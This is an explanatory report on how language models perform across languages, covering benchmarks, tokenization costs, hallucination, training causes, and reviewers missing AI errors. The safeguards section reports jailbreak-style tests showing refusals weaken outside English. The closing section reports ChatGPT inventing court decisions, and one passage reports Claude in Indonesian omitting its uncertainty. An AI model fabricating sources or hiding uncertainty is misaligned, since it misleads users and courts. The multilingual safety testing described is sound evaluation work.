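Most of the tests described so far were in English, and their results may not hold in other languages. On translated exam questions, the best models now score almost as well in Swahili as in English. The gaps are much wider for small models, agents and tasks that depend on a good command of the language.

### Translated tests and local tests

The easiest way to compare a model's performance across languages is to translate an English test. The usual choice is MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, from algebra to law. OpenAI had professional translators put it into 14 languages, a version called MMMLU. Global-MMLU covers 42 languages with a mixture of human and machine translation, and MMLU-ProX does the same for a harder version of the test in 29 languages. Since the questions are the same in every language, a difference in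 scores should come from the language alone.

The alternative is to collect questions in each language. INCLUDE takes its questions from regional academic and professional exams in 44 languages. For Global PIQA, researchers from dozens of countries wrote questions in more than 100 languages about everyday physical situations, and many of the questions involve local foods and customs. OpenAI's IndQA covers Indian culture in 12 languages and uses experts' marking criteria instead of multiple-choice options. For its 2024 model GPT-4o, OpenAI also worked with outside researchers on tests in five African languages: Amharic, Hausa, Northern Sotho, Swahili and Yoruba.

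Local questions are closer to what people in a region would ask, so they are better for finding out whether a model is useful there. But if a model scores 85% in Greek and 80% in Telugu on such a test, the Telugu questions may have been harder. Translated tests are better for measuring the gap between languages.

### How a test can misstate the gap

A bad translation can make a question unanswerable. Suppose a model gets 95% of sound questions right and guesses among four options on the unanswerable ones. If 5% of the translated questions are unanswerable, its score drops by 3.5 points, even if its command of the language is perfect. That drop is larger than the gap between English and Yoruba for the best current models.

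Translated tests can also overstate a model's ability, because the questions still reflect the English-speaking culture they were written in. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) found that 28% of MMLU questions require culturally sensitive knowledge. Of the questions that need geographical knowledge, 84.9% are about North America or Europe. A model can therefore do well on the Yoruba version while knowing little about Nigeria. MMLU has also been public since 2020, so a model may have memorized a question in English and only need to recognize its translation.

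Sometimes a test question is translated correctly, but its expected answer doesn't hold in every country. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) describe an example in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*, for which safety institutes and other government bodies from eight countries and the EU tested two models in ten languages. One question was meant to test whether a model would help someone violate the copyright of T. S. Eliot's "The Waste Land". The Canadian team that reviewed the Cantonese answers applied Canadian law, under which the copyright had expired in 2016, so there was no copyright to violate.

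Models that grade longer answers can also be less accurate in some languages. The institutes had people check one such model's decisions. These reviewers disagreed with the model on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In Cantonese, English, Malay and Swahili, the figure was 5% or less.

The amount of text available in each language does not explain this order, since Japanese has far more text than Swahili. The mix of questions probably matters too, because most disagreements outside English were on questions meant to trick the model into breaking its rules, and the Cantonese test left those questions out.

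Grading errors can create a gap or hide one. Suppose 80% of a model's answers are acceptable in each of two languages. A grader that makes random errors on 3% of answers in the first language and 15% in the second will report 78% and 71%. The grader's most common mistake, however, was to accept answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful help, which raises the score instead of adding random error. If it wrongly accepted 15% of all answers in a language where only 65% were acceptable, it would report 80%, and the language would appear to have no problem.

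### Scores of current models

Anthropic's *Multilingual support* page gives each model's Global-MMLU scores as a percentage of its English score. The next table compares the company's strongest and smallest current models with two models from 2025. The older figures come from an earlier version of the page, which used OpenAI's human translations, so the comparison over time is only approximate.

| Language | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Claude Opus 4.1 (2025) | Claude Haiku 4.5 (2025) |
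|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Spanish | 99.8% | 98.1% | 98.1% | 96.4% |
| Hindi | 99.4% | 96.6% | 96.8% | 92.4% |
| Bengali | 99.2% | 95.4% | 95.7% | 90.4% |
| Swahili | 99.2% | 94.0% | 89.8% | 78.3% |
| Yoruba | 98.5% | 87.0% | 80.3% | 52.7% |

Opus 4.1 scored 19.7% lower in Yoruba than in English. Little more than a year later, Fable 5.2 scored 1.5% lower. Haiku 5.5, a small and cheap model, has a smaller gap than Opus 4.1 had, but still scores 13% lower in Yoruba. A company that picks a cheaper model may notice little difference in Spanish but a large one in Yoruba.

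Relative scores make gaps look smaller than they feel to a user, who notices errors. If a model gets 90% right in one language and 80% in another, the absolute gap is 10 points and the relative gap is 11%, but the second group of users sees twice as many errors. If A is the accuracy in English and r is the relative score in another language, the ratio of the error rates is

(1 − rA) / (1 − A)

The current page doesn't give A, the accuracy in English. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the previous version, reports an average of 94.0% over 42 languages, so about 95% in English is a reasonable guess for Fable 5.2. Fable 5.2 would then get 93.6% right in Yoruba, and its error rate would be more than a quarter higher than in English (6.4% rather than 5%). If Haiku 5.5 gets 90% right in English, it would get 78.3% right in Yoruba and make 2.2 times as many errors as in English.

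The same relative score also implies a larger proportional increase in errors when the model is more accurate in English. At a relative score of 98.5%, the error rate is 28% higher than in English for a model that gets 95% right in English, but only about 14% higher for one that gets 90%.

Fable 5.2's small gap in Yoruba could be somewhat larger than it looks. Anthropic left out questions that its safety filters blocked or that the model did not answer, up to 1.7% of the questions for each score. If 1.7% of the Yoruba questions were left out and each counted as a failure, the estimated error rate would be 8.0% instead of 6.4%. The small gap also limits how bad the Yoruba translation can be. The model scored only about 1.4 points lower in Yoruba than in English, so it can't have had to guess on more than about 2% of the questions, unless it knew the answers from memory.

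Independent results for models from early 2026 show the same pattern. In Artificial Analysis' *Multilingual AI Model Benchmark Compare Leading LLMs by Language*, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview came first in Swahili, Yoruba and Burmese. The Japanese edition of the page gives it absolute scores of 95 in English, 94 in Chinese and Hindi, and 93 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 95 in English and 92 in Hindi, so it made roughly 60% more errors in Hindi.

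An average can hide poor results in individual languages. A model that scored 95% in 40 languages and 74% in two others would average 94.0%, the same as Fable 5.1. Speakers of the two weak languages would see about five times as many errors as everyone else, and a developer who reported only the average would leave out the scores that matter most to them.

Scores on local questions are also high. Fable 5.1 averaged 93.0% on MILU, which tests culturally grounded knowledge in ten Indian languages and English. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 scored 93.2% on Global-MMLU, a translated test, 92.9% on MILU and 90.5% on INCLUDE. Its error rate was 40% higher on INCLUDE than on Global-MMLU. Weaker local knowledge might explain the difference, but the two tests have different questions and cover different languages, so it might equally be that the exams in INCLUDE are harder.

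The gap used to be very large. OpenAI's GPT-4o system card reports that, on one test for African languages, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 80.3% in English, 62.1% in Swahili, 27.3% in Yoruba and 6.1% in Amharic. GPT-4o mini scored higher in Amharic, at 42.7%, but still far below its 93.9% in English.

New releases have not always brought progress. According to MultiLingual's *GPT-5*, a language-industry trade article, the ordinary version of GPT-5 scored slightly below OpenAI's older o3 in all 13 translated languages, and the reasoning version scored about the same as o3.

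### Writing, translation and longer tasks

A model can pick the right option in a multiple-choice test without being able to write the language well. *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) separates fluency, the ability to produce text that looks right, from proficiency, which includes noticing when text is wrong. Its example is Finnish, where the vowels in a suffix have to match those in the word. A model may write a natural-sounding Finnish paragraph and still accept a sentence that breaks this rule, even though a child would notice the error.

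Professional linguists wrote sentences in each of 30 languages to test grammar that has no equivalent in English. More than 50 models then classified each sentence as correct or incorrect. The score was the correlation between the models' answers and the right ones, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best model reached only 0.36. This would correspond to 68% accuracy if half the sentences were incorrect and models accepted incorrect sentences as often as they rejected correct ones. In fact, they accepted incorrect sentences more often, which makes them poorly suited to proofreading.

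The linguists had kept the sentences that current models found hardest, so the models would do better on ordinary mistakes. Still, the result shows that a model's ability to write well in a language is weak evidence that it can find mistakes in that language. A model asked to proofread a notice it wrote in Finnish may catch few of the mistakes.

Burkert and colleagues also tested translation by having a model translate an English text into another language and back. A panel of models then compared the result with the original. Both texts are in English, so the graders don't need to be good at the language being tested. But a good final text doesn't guarantee that the translation into the other language was good. For example, a model could leave a difficult word in English, and that word would still match the original at the end.

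Models did much worse at this task in low-resource languages, although the gap is shrinking with newer models. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) found a similar pattern when models translated texts through sequences of languages. Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest model in its comparison, averaged 93.0 out of 100 on high-resource sequences, 91.6 on medium-resource ones and 79.4 on low-resource ones. The next-best model averaged 64.4 on the low-resource sequences. These gaps are far wider than Fable 5.2's on Global-MMLU, though Fable 5.2 is also newer.

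Agents also show a wide gap. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Costa-jussà, 2026) tested seven agents, including frontier models, on tasks translated from English into ten languages. Results were measured by pass@3, which requires only one success in three attempts. Every agent scored lower in the other languages than in English, by 8.8 to 18.4 points. The losses came mainly from coordinating tools rather than from calculation, and larger models did not close the gap.

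Costa-jussà attributes 55% of that gap to the models, which would then account for very roughly 5 to 10 points. Faulty translation affected at least 6.4% of task-language combinations. Even the models' share is several times Fable 5.2's gap on exam questions in Yoruba. A likely reason is that a model with only a vague understanding of a multiple-choice question can still answer correctly, because the options show what the question is about, whereas an agent that misreads who should receive an email sends it to the wrong person.

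### Does hallucination depend on the language?

Models might be expected to invent more facts in languages with less training text, and early work supported this. In *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models*, Chataigner, Taïk and Farnadi (2024) had three families of open models write biographies in 19 languages and compared the biographies with Wikipedia pages. Hallucination rates varied, especially between high- and low-resource languages.

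*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025), by contrast, tested six families of open models in 30 languages and found that hallucination rates, adjusted for answer length, seemed unrelated to how much digital text a language has. The questions called for long answers, and a trained detector marked the hallucinated tokens. High-resource languages had more of these tokens in total because the answers were longer. Smaller models and models that support more languages hallucinated more.

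*A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (Thoresen and Smart, 2026) tested five open models in English, German, Danish and Icelandic, and also found consistently higher hallucination rates in the lower-resource languages, particularly Icelandic. Up to 60% of the answers from the smallest model, which has 0.6 billion parameters, contained at least one hallucination. Larger models generally did better.

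The results may disagree partly because they measure hallucination differently. Suppose 5% of a model's sentences contain a hallucination, whatever the language. A ten-sentence answer then has a 40% chance of containing at least one, and a four-sentence answer has a 19% chance. Counting flawed answers therefore makes languages with longer answers look worse. Measuring the share of tokens that are hallucinated avoids this problem.

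The detectors are another weak point, because they are themselves language models or classifiers and may be less accurate in small languages. If so, random errors would blur any real relationship. Comparison with Wikipedia has a similar problem, since a short page in a small language may omit a true statement. The 2025 study is the best evidence on the general pattern because it covers 30 languages. A comparison of four languages can't separate the effect of resources from anything else that is unusual about Icelandic. It is reasonable to expect more hallucination in a low-resource language, but not to assume that the rate rises steadily as the amount of text falls.

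None of these studies tested a frontier model, and AA-Omniscience, which covers the newest ones, has only English questions. The high scores on Global-MMLU don't measure how often these models hallucinate in other languages, because a multiple-choice test doesn't let them invent an answer.

Models may also warn users less in some languages. *One Model, Many Personalities* (hilaryan, 2026) summarizes research that Anthropic published in July on how Claude's behaviour changes with the language of a conversation. Claude tended to be rigorous and challenge the user's assumptions in English and Russian, but in Indonesian it tended to carry out the request without mentioning its uncertainty. If so, an Indonesian user could receive the same error as an English speaker with less reason to doubt it.

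### Wrong languages, dialects and mixed speech

Models sometimes reply in the wrong language, an error that multiple-choice scores don't measure. In the institutes' tests, some replies mixed languages in every language except English and French. In Malay and Cantonese, the models switched to similar languages. Nonsensical answers were more common in Farsi, Telugu and Swahili.

One Telugu question asked whether a man in Yokohama was someone's biological parent. The answer began with barely comprehensible Telugu about a film star, then switched to an English paragraph, repeated twice in all, in which the actress Reese Witherspoon lived in Reykjavik but was born in New Orleans. Both models in those tests date from 2024, and failures this severe are presumably rarer in current models. *Left Behind*, the 2026 test in Kazakh and Mongolian, still needed a rule for replies in a neighbouring language.

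Anthropic advises developers to state the language of the reply in the standing instructions rather than let the model infer it. It also recommends writing in a language's native script. This advice helps a business that controls its own software more than it helps people who habitually type Hindi or Arabic in Latin letters.

Dialects are harder to test because testers need an agreed right answer, so Burkert and colleagues included only languages with a widely accepted written standard. They acknowledge that this favours languages with institutional support. They left out Kurdish, which has two competing standards and two writing systems. They also tested Arabic only in its standard written form, which differs from what people speak, so a good score in Arabic doesn't establish that a model understands a question in Moroccan or Iraqi Arabic.

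Cantonese does not fit neatly into the categories. It has more than 85 million native speakers but no standard spelling, and it shares much of its vocabulary with Mandarin. When the Canadian team prepared its questions, the translation software kept confusing the two, so a native speaker had to correct the output heavily. Cantonese was not on the list of supported languages for either model in the exercise. Vij and colleagues cite earlier work that found a performance difference of around 20% between Cantonese and English.

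Many people also mix languages within a sentence. IndQA includes Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, as one of its 12 languages, but the main translated tests don't include mixed-language text. Translators can also mix languages by accident, such as by leaving English names in a question. The institutes warned that this makes a safety test less effective.

### Do safeguards hold in every language?

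Developers train models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with a crime. If this training worked only in English, anyone could get around it with a translation program. The institutes ran their joint exercise mainly to develop a common way of testing for this. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts about privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. People then judged whether each answer was acceptable, meaning it was relevant and did not enable harm.

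Safeguards were generally a little weaker in languages other than English, including Mandarin and Japanese, which have plenty of training text. Results in every language were within about 10–15% of the English result. On average, one model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time and the other 73.7%, so the choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of language. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points in a single category.

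The models were weakest at resisting attempts to trick them, especially outside English. Results were particularly poor in Japanese, Korean and Swahili, where only about half of at least one model's answers were acceptable. In most languages, the models did best on intellectual property. On privacy, English was less safe than some other languages. Its share of acceptable answers was about 8% below the best language's for one model and about 14% below for the other.

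When an answer was acceptable in one language but not in English, or the reverse, the cause was usually a real difference in what the model wrote. Differences between human judges explained fewer than a fifth of these cases. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models refused without a blunt "no", in keeping with local ideas of politeness. A grader that looks for an explicit refusal could miss these answers.

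The results come from one run per language and, for most languages, a small number of reviewers. The two models were also much less capable than those of late 2026. The exercise gives a good reason to test safeguards in each language separately, but its results don't show how large the differences are in a current model.

### Languages that the tests leave out

The world has roughly 7,000 living languages. Global-MMLU covers 42 of them and INCLUDE covers 44. The reading test Belebele has 122 language variants, and FLORES-200, a set of translated texts used to test machine translation, has 200. Thoresen and Smart generated artificial examples of hallucination for 215 languages but tested models in only four. Even the widest of these collections covers only about 3% of the world's languages, and developers usually publish scores for far fewer.

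The number of languages without any test is not known exactly, because specialist projects cover some that the well-known benchmarks omit. Africa has more than 2,000 languages, but Data Science for Social Impact's *AfirkaLLM Part 1* (2026) reports that Common Crawl, the public archive of web pages that supplies much training text, recognizes only 28 of them. Building a test for one of the others may require collecting text first.

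A small test is still worth running because it can reveal large gaps. Suppose a health service writes 100 questions in a local language and a model gets 90 right. The margin of error is about six points either way, so the test couldn't detect a gap as small as Fable 5.2's in Yoruba. But it would easily reveal a model that gets only half as many questions right as it does in English. Haiku 4.5 came close to that in Yoruba in 2025.

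## Why do models do worse in some languages?

Haiku 4.5's poor results in Yoruba could have come from any of several stages of its development. The web has little Yoruba text to learn from, and the same content takes more tokens in Yoruba than in English. Facts a model learns in one language don't always carry over to another, and developers have far fewer ratings of non-English answers. Only some of these causes weaken as models grow.

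### How much text each language has

The next table compares each language's number of speakers, including second-language speakers, with its share of websites on 15 August 2026, from W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites*.

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of websites |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1,493 | 49.5% |
| Spanish | 561 | 6.0% |
| German | 133 | 5.9% |
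| Japanese | 126 | 4.9% |
| Mandarin Chinese | 1,183 | 1.3% (all Chinese) |
| Indonesian | 255 | 1.2% |
| Standard Arabic | 335 | 0.6% (all Arabic) |
| Bengali | 274 | 0.1% |

German has on the order of 100 times as many websites per speaker as Bengali. The languages that each have at least 0.1% of websites add up to nearly 100%, so all other languages together probably have less than 1%. These include Swahili, Yoruba and Hindi, which has 611 million speakers.

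Counting websites is a crude way to measure text. The shares add up to 100%, so each site evidently counts under one language, but many sites have several. OBDILCI's *WWW State of Multilingualism* (2026) estimates that 15% of sites are multilingual, with five languages each on average. That would mean an average of 1.6 language versions per site across the web, so counting only one per site would miss more than a third of them. Sites also differ in size. Frontier models do almost as well in Chinese as in English, so Chinese must make up a much larger share of text than its 1.3% share of websites.

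Page counts are closer to what a model reads. Common Crawl, whose archive supplies much training text, acknowledges that its data has "always been biased towards English". Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically generated and unaudited summary of Common Crawl's statistics, puts Amharic at 0.0046% of pages. That is about one page in 22,000 for a language with 78 million speakers. Developers can give small languages extra weight in training, but they are limited to the text that exists. With less text, more facts appear only once or not at all, which leads to more guessing, in line with the singleton rate argument.

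Some of the text in small languages is also poor, because a larger share of it comes from web pages translated by software. Suppose people have written a million pages in one language and a billion in another, and software adds a million translated pages to each. Machine translation then makes up half of the text in the first language and about 0.1% in the second. A model trained on the first language learns the software's mistakes and stiff phrasing as normal usage. The translated pages also add little local knowledge, because their content comes from elsewhere. Good machine translation is difficult to detect, so it is hard to say how much training text this affects.

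### More tokens for the same sentence

A program called a tokenizer splits text into tokens from a fixed list, the vocabulary. To build the vocabulary, developers usually start with single bytes, the units in which computers store text, and repeatedly merge the adjacent pair that occurs most often in a large sample. After enough merges, common English words are single tokens. An English letter takes one byte, a Russian or Arabic letter takes two, and a character in most Indian scripts takes three. If the sample contains too little text in a script, its characters remain split across multiple tokens.

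*BrahmicTokenizer-131K* (Shravan, 2026) gives the example of a 37-character sentence in Odia, a language of eastern India, that means "Odia is the official language of Odisha state." Mistral's tokenizer splits it into 99 tokens. Its vocabulary of about 131,000 tokens has none for the Odia script, so 31 of the characters take three tokens each and the other six take one. At this tokenizer's average of 1.27 tokens per English word, the eight-word English version would need about 10 tokens, roughly a tenth as many. A version of OpenAI's tokenizer cut down to the same vocabulary size splits the Odia sentence into 39 tokens, about four times the English estimate.

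*The Invisible Language Tax* (Serval, 2026) counted the tokens in 1,997 English news sentences and in their professional translations. The token premium is the number of tokens in the translation divided by the number in the English original.

| Language | OpenAI (GPT-5) | Google (Gemma 3) | DeepSeek | Qwen3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese (simplified) | 1.26 | 1.09 | 0.95 | 1.03 | 1.40 |
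| French | 1.36 | 1.41 | 1.55 | 1.56 | 1.31 |
| Wolof | 1.62 | 1.64 | 1.75 | 1.79 | 1.73 |
| Hindi | 1.61 | 1.34 | 2.90 | 4.56 | 1.84 |
| Khmer | 3.24 | 2.43 | 6.46 | 6.27 | 14.32 |

The premium depends heavily on the script. Wolof, a West African language, has far less digital text than Hindi, but its premium is lower on three of the five tokenizers because it uses the Latin alphabet. Part of the premium comes from the length of the text. The French translation has 18% more characters than the English original, so it would need more tokens even if the tokenizer handled both languages equally well.

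A language's tokenization premium, P, is the number of tokens a text takes in that language divided by the number it takes in English. At a fixed price per token, the text costs P times as much as in English. An answer also takes about P times as long to write, because the model produces one token at a time. The context window, the maximum number of tokens a model can take into account at once, holds 1/P as much content. *Measuring the Tokenization Premium* (Roy, Roy and Patel, 2026) reports a premium of 1.56 for Bengali with GPT-4o's tokenizer. At that premium, a window of 128,000 tokens holds as much content as 82,000 tokens of English. At a premium of 14.32, as for Khmer with Mistral's tokenizer, it would hold as much as about 9,000.

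Long conversations can widen the cost gap between languages. Google doubles the input price of Gemini 3.1 Pro once a prompt exceeds 200,000 tokens. Serval simulated an agent that adds 5,000 English tokens, or the French equivalent, at every turn and sends the whole history each time. The French version reaches the higher price at turn 29 and the English one at turn 41. Between those turns, a French turn costs 2.8 times as much as an English one, although it has only 1.41 times as many tokens.

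Premiums are less useful for comparing companies, because tokenizers also differ in how many tokens they use for English. The current Claude tokenizer has an ordinary French premium of 1.45, but it splits the English news text into 84,000 tokens, while the other tokenizers split it into 52,000 to 54,000. It splits the French text into 122,000 tokens, compared with 71,000 for Mistral's. The price of a whole document is therefore a better basis for comparison than the price per token.

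Token premiums have fallen for many languages. Petrov and colleagues, whom Serval credits with the idea of a token premium, found premiums of up to 15 in 2023. In an Oxford study described in Tom's Hardware's *AI Fees Up to 15x Cheaper for English Than Other Languages*, one sentence took 17 tokens in English and 198 in Burmese. The University of New Mexico's *How LLMs read* (2026) counts the tokens in a request for a train ticket to Tokyo. The Arabic version takes 34 tokens with GPT-4's tokenizer and 19 with GPT-5's, while the English version takes 13 with both.

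GPT-5's tokenizer has twice as large a vocabulary as GPT-4's, but a larger vocabulary helps only if it covers the script. Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, compared 11 tokenizers on African languages. For Amharic, OpenAI's current tokenizer uses 9.0 tokens per word and that of Google's Gemma 4 uses 3.0. Gemma 4 has the largest vocabulary of the 11, yet it does no better than most of the others on N'Ko, a script for Bambara and related West African languages. Qwen 3, with a much smaller vocabulary, needs about 30% fewer tokens for it. (Somide counts tokens per word rather than per text, so these results are reliable for comparing tokenizers on one language but not for comparing languages.)

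It is less clear whether extra tokens also make answers worse. Somide found no correlation between the number of tokens per word and GPT-4o's accuracy in 15 African languages (r = 0.04). The model got 59% right in Amharic and only 37% in Wolof, even though Amharic uses almost five times as many tokens per word. But with just 15 languages, the true correlation could lie anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5, and *The Token Tax* (2025) found that more tokens per word predicted lower accuracy across 16 African languages. Splitting words into many pieces may reduce accuracy somewhat, but the Wolof result suggests that a shortage of training text reduces it more.

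### Shared concepts with a tilt towards English

The evidence suggests that languages share much of a model's internal machinery. If a model learned each language separately, a language with little text would get no help from the others. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) studied Llama models, whose training text was mostly English. At each layer, they worked out which token the hidden state would produce if the computation ended there.

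In the first layers, the hidden states did not yet correspond to any sensible next word. In the middle layers they did, but the English version of the word was more likely than the version in the language of the text. If the right word was the French "fleur", for example, "flower" would have a higher probability in these layers. The probability shifted to the right language only in the last layers. Wendler and colleagues interpret the middle layers as representing concepts that lie closer to English words than to words in other languages. They don't conclude that the model translates everything into English.

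Reading hidden states this way doesn't show that the model uses the concepts. Anthropic's researchers tested whether it does in their 2025 work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, by changing features while the model gave the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The same features for smallness and for opposites were active in all three languages, alongside separate features for the language itself. When the researchers replaced the features for "small" with ones for "hot", the model gave a word for "cold" in each language, and when they replaced the features for opposites with ones for synonyms, it gave a word like "little". Changing the language features changed the language of the answer but kept its meaning.

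These interventions show that the answers depended on shared concepts, at least for a few simple words. The shared features were connected more directly to English words, so English acted as a default and other languages needed additional features to override it. This could cause errors where languages divide up meanings differently. Russian, for instance, has separate everyday words for light and dark blue, so a model using a concept close to the English "blue" would have to choose between them late in its computation.

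### Facts that do not carry over

If all of a model's knowledge were stored in shared concepts, it could answer a question equally well in every language it understands. Goldman, Shaham and Malkin (2025) tested this in *ECLeKTic* with facts that are well documented in only one language. They chose subjects with an article in only one of 12 language editions of Wikipedia, wrote a question about each article in its own language, and translated the question into the other 11. The models had to answer from memory.

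If a model answers a question correctly in the original language but fails in another, it has stored the fact but not carried it over. All eight models, including the best available at the time, had trouble carrying facts over to other languages, even when they answered well in the original.

The design assumes that Wikipedia reflects the training data. But a fact missing from French Wikipedia may appear on other French pages, so models could answer in French without transferring the fact from another language. That would make them look better at transfer than they are. A translator's unusual spelling of an obscure name would make them look worse, because they might not recognize the name.

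Names may also explain why models can share concepts across languages but not facts. The word "small" and its translations are very common in every major language, which gives a model many chances to connect them. The name of a Greek village may appear almost entirely in Greek letters, so a model could store facts about the village without connecting them to the name in Latin letters. In the 2026 study by Bandarkar and colleagues, models were more often right when the question was in the same script as the language the fact came from. This fits the explanation, because a shared script makes names look alike. It is still a hypothesis, because the experiments with "small" and "hot" did not involve obscure names.

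A model may miss an answer when it reasons in English but find it when it reasons in another language, such as Japanese in the example from Diskind and colleagues. A user who suspects that a fact comes from Greek sources could therefore ask in Greek, or at least include the Greek spelling of the name.

### Fewer ratings outside English

Post-training adds another imbalance. Developers often use people's choices between two answers to teach a model what a good answer looks like. *mR3* (2025) describes a public collection of about 140,000 such votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots. The votes cover 126 languages, but 52% are in English, 10% in Polish, 7% in Russian and 5% in Chinese. The other 122 languages share the remaining 26%, an average of about 300 votes each, and most of them probably have fewer.

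Developers use such votes to train a reward model to predict which answer people would prefer. The reward model then scores answers during reinforcement learning. If it can't tell good Swahili from bad, training will reward some of the wrong answers. Similarly, the graders in the safety institutes' tests made many more errors in some languages than in others. But reward models are improving. *CroCo* (2026) reports results for three recent models on a benchmark covering 23 non-English languages. Two of them chose the better answer more often than the models in the benchmark's original study, and the third was competitive.

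Adding even one language to English in post-training can help. *English is Not All You Need* (2026) compared models post-trained in English alone with models post-trained in English and one other language. The bilingual versions did better in 74% of the configurations tested. Post-training in almost any language improved results in all languages, as one would expect if languages share concepts. The 74% figure counts improvements of any size, so it doesn't show how much a developer would gain.

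### What the remedies achieve

Training on more text is the obvious remedy, but a collection can include a language without having enough text to teach it. FineWeb-2, an open collection of web text, covers 1,915 languages, and *DCAD-2000* (2025) presents a collection that covers more than 2,000. *DCAD-2000* criticizes FineWeb-2 for having too few languages with medium or large amounts of data. It is also hard to tell how much a frontier model improves with additional text. Anthropic nearly closed the gap in Yoruba exam scores for its strongest model, but changes other than training data may explain the improvement.

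Developers can make more training text in a language by automatically translating English pages. This teaches a model words, grammar and general knowledge in that language, but no local facts. It also works worst for low-resource languages, which need it most, because models make more errors when translating into them, and a model trained on those translations would pick up the errors.

Better tokenizers clearly make models cheaper and faster to use. In a controlled experiment, Serval raised the share of French in a tokenizer's training text from 0% to 25%, and the French premium fell from about 1.8 to 1.17. Raising the share further to 75% reduced the number of French tokens by only 2.3% and increased the number of English tokens by 3.8%. Shravan replaced 2,372 little-used tokens, less than 2% of the vocabulary, mostly with pieces of Indian scripts. The Odia sentence then took 21 tokens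 instead of 39, and English text took almost exactly as many as before.

A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary can encode many languages in fewer tokens. *A Multi-Word Tokenizer for 204 Languages That Needs Fewer Tokens Than GPT-4o's* (2026) describes a version with a vocabulary of 262,144 that needs fewer tokens than GPT-4o's in 182 of the 204 languages, including 73% fewer for Odia and 10% fewer for English. These results don't show that a model would give better answers. A developer can't simply put a new tokenizer into a finished model, because the model would first have to learn what the new tokens mean.

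Users can try translating a question into English first. Let r be the model's score in the original language relative to English, and t the share of questions that survive translation. If the model fails every question that does not survive, translating first is better only when

t > r

For Haiku 4.5 in Yoruba, r was 52.7%, so even a mediocre translator would have helped. To help Haiku 5.5, a translator would have to preserve more than 87.0% of questions, and to help Fable 5.2, more than 98.5%. These thresholds come from multiple-choice questions. Translating first may be worthwhile on tasks where a model's gap is wider, such as the agent tasks that Costa-jussà translated.

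Translation saves less money than you would expect from the token counts, because the translating model still has to read the question and write the final answer in the original language. The savings come from the steps in between, such as long reasoning in English. Somide recommends working directly in the local language when the model is good enough, since translation adds cost and delay and can change the meaning.

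Regional models are another option. Sarvam-30B, from the Indian company Sarvam, uses 2.0 tokens per Odia word, compared with 6.8 for OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, and the two are almost equal in English. An earlier model, Sarvam-1, also handles Indian languages efficiently but uses about 16% more tokens for English than Shravan's tokenizer. However, not every regional model has an efficient tokenizer for regional languages. Sarvam-m, from the same company, has essentially the same tokenizer as Mistral and uses 18.2 tokens per Odia word.

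Using fewer tokens makes a model cheaper to run but not necessarily more accurate. Frontier models already score about 93% on MILU, the test of Indian cultural knowledge, which leaves a regional model little room to beat them. A regional model may still be the better choice for an organization that needs low prices or wants to run the model on its own computers.

### Will larger models close the gap on their own?

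The argument for scale is that larger models share more concepts between languages. A model that has already learned what a loan or a fever is only has to learn the words for them in a new language. Anthropic's researchers found that Claude 3.5 Haiku shared more than twice as large a proportion of its features between languages as a smaller model did. Fable 5.2's smaller gap in Yoruba, compared with Haiku 5.5's, is consistent with this. On this view, languages with little written text will keep catching up without much special effort, because each larger model needs less text to connect their words to what it already knows.

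The case against relying on scale is that a larger model can't learn a village's history or a local farming practice if the information exists only in speech. Scale also doesn't change a tokenizer that leaves out a script, as the results for N'Ko show. On the agent tasks in OmnilingualGAIA2, larger models failed to close the gap. On this view, models will improve on general knowledge in languages with little text, but will remain behind in natural phrasing, local facts and cost until someone collects more text and recordings.

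The evidence that model size matters is strongest for translated exam questions, which test knowledge that exists in many languages, and weak for local knowledge and languages with hardly any text. Haiku 5.5 and Fable 5.2 may also differ in more than size, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of size.

The two sides disagree mainly about how little text is enough, and current benchmarks can't settle that because they leave out most of the languages in question. Researchers could test it more directly by training models of several sizes on the same small amount of text in one language and the same large amount in others. If the gap between that language and English kept shrinking as the models grew, scale would be making up for the missing text. If the gap levelled off, the language would need more text, however large the model.

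## Do people catch the errors?

Many organizations rely on a person to review what a model writes, because a wrong answer does little harm if someone notices it in time. Court records and corrected reports mostly show reviewers failing to check the output. Experiments with planted errors show that trained professionals are also prone to missing errors when they do check.

### Invented citations in court

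Courts keep the best public record of these failures, because judges and opposing lawyers have a reason to look up the cases a filing cites, and judges explain their rulings in writing. In the 2023 case *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers suing an airline cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the court questioned the citations, the lawyers submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000.

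Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher at HEC Paris, records such cases in a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. Each entry is a decision in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on material a model made up. Most involve fake citations, but some involve false quotations or misrepresented real cases. An accusation alone doesn't normally count, though Charlotin includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI.

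The database had 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed the 1,492 US entries in October. People representing themselves accounted for 885 of them and lawyers for 587. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to that point. Judges occasionally make the same mistake. *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (Langham, 2026) attributes four of the US cases from the first seven months of 2026 to judges.

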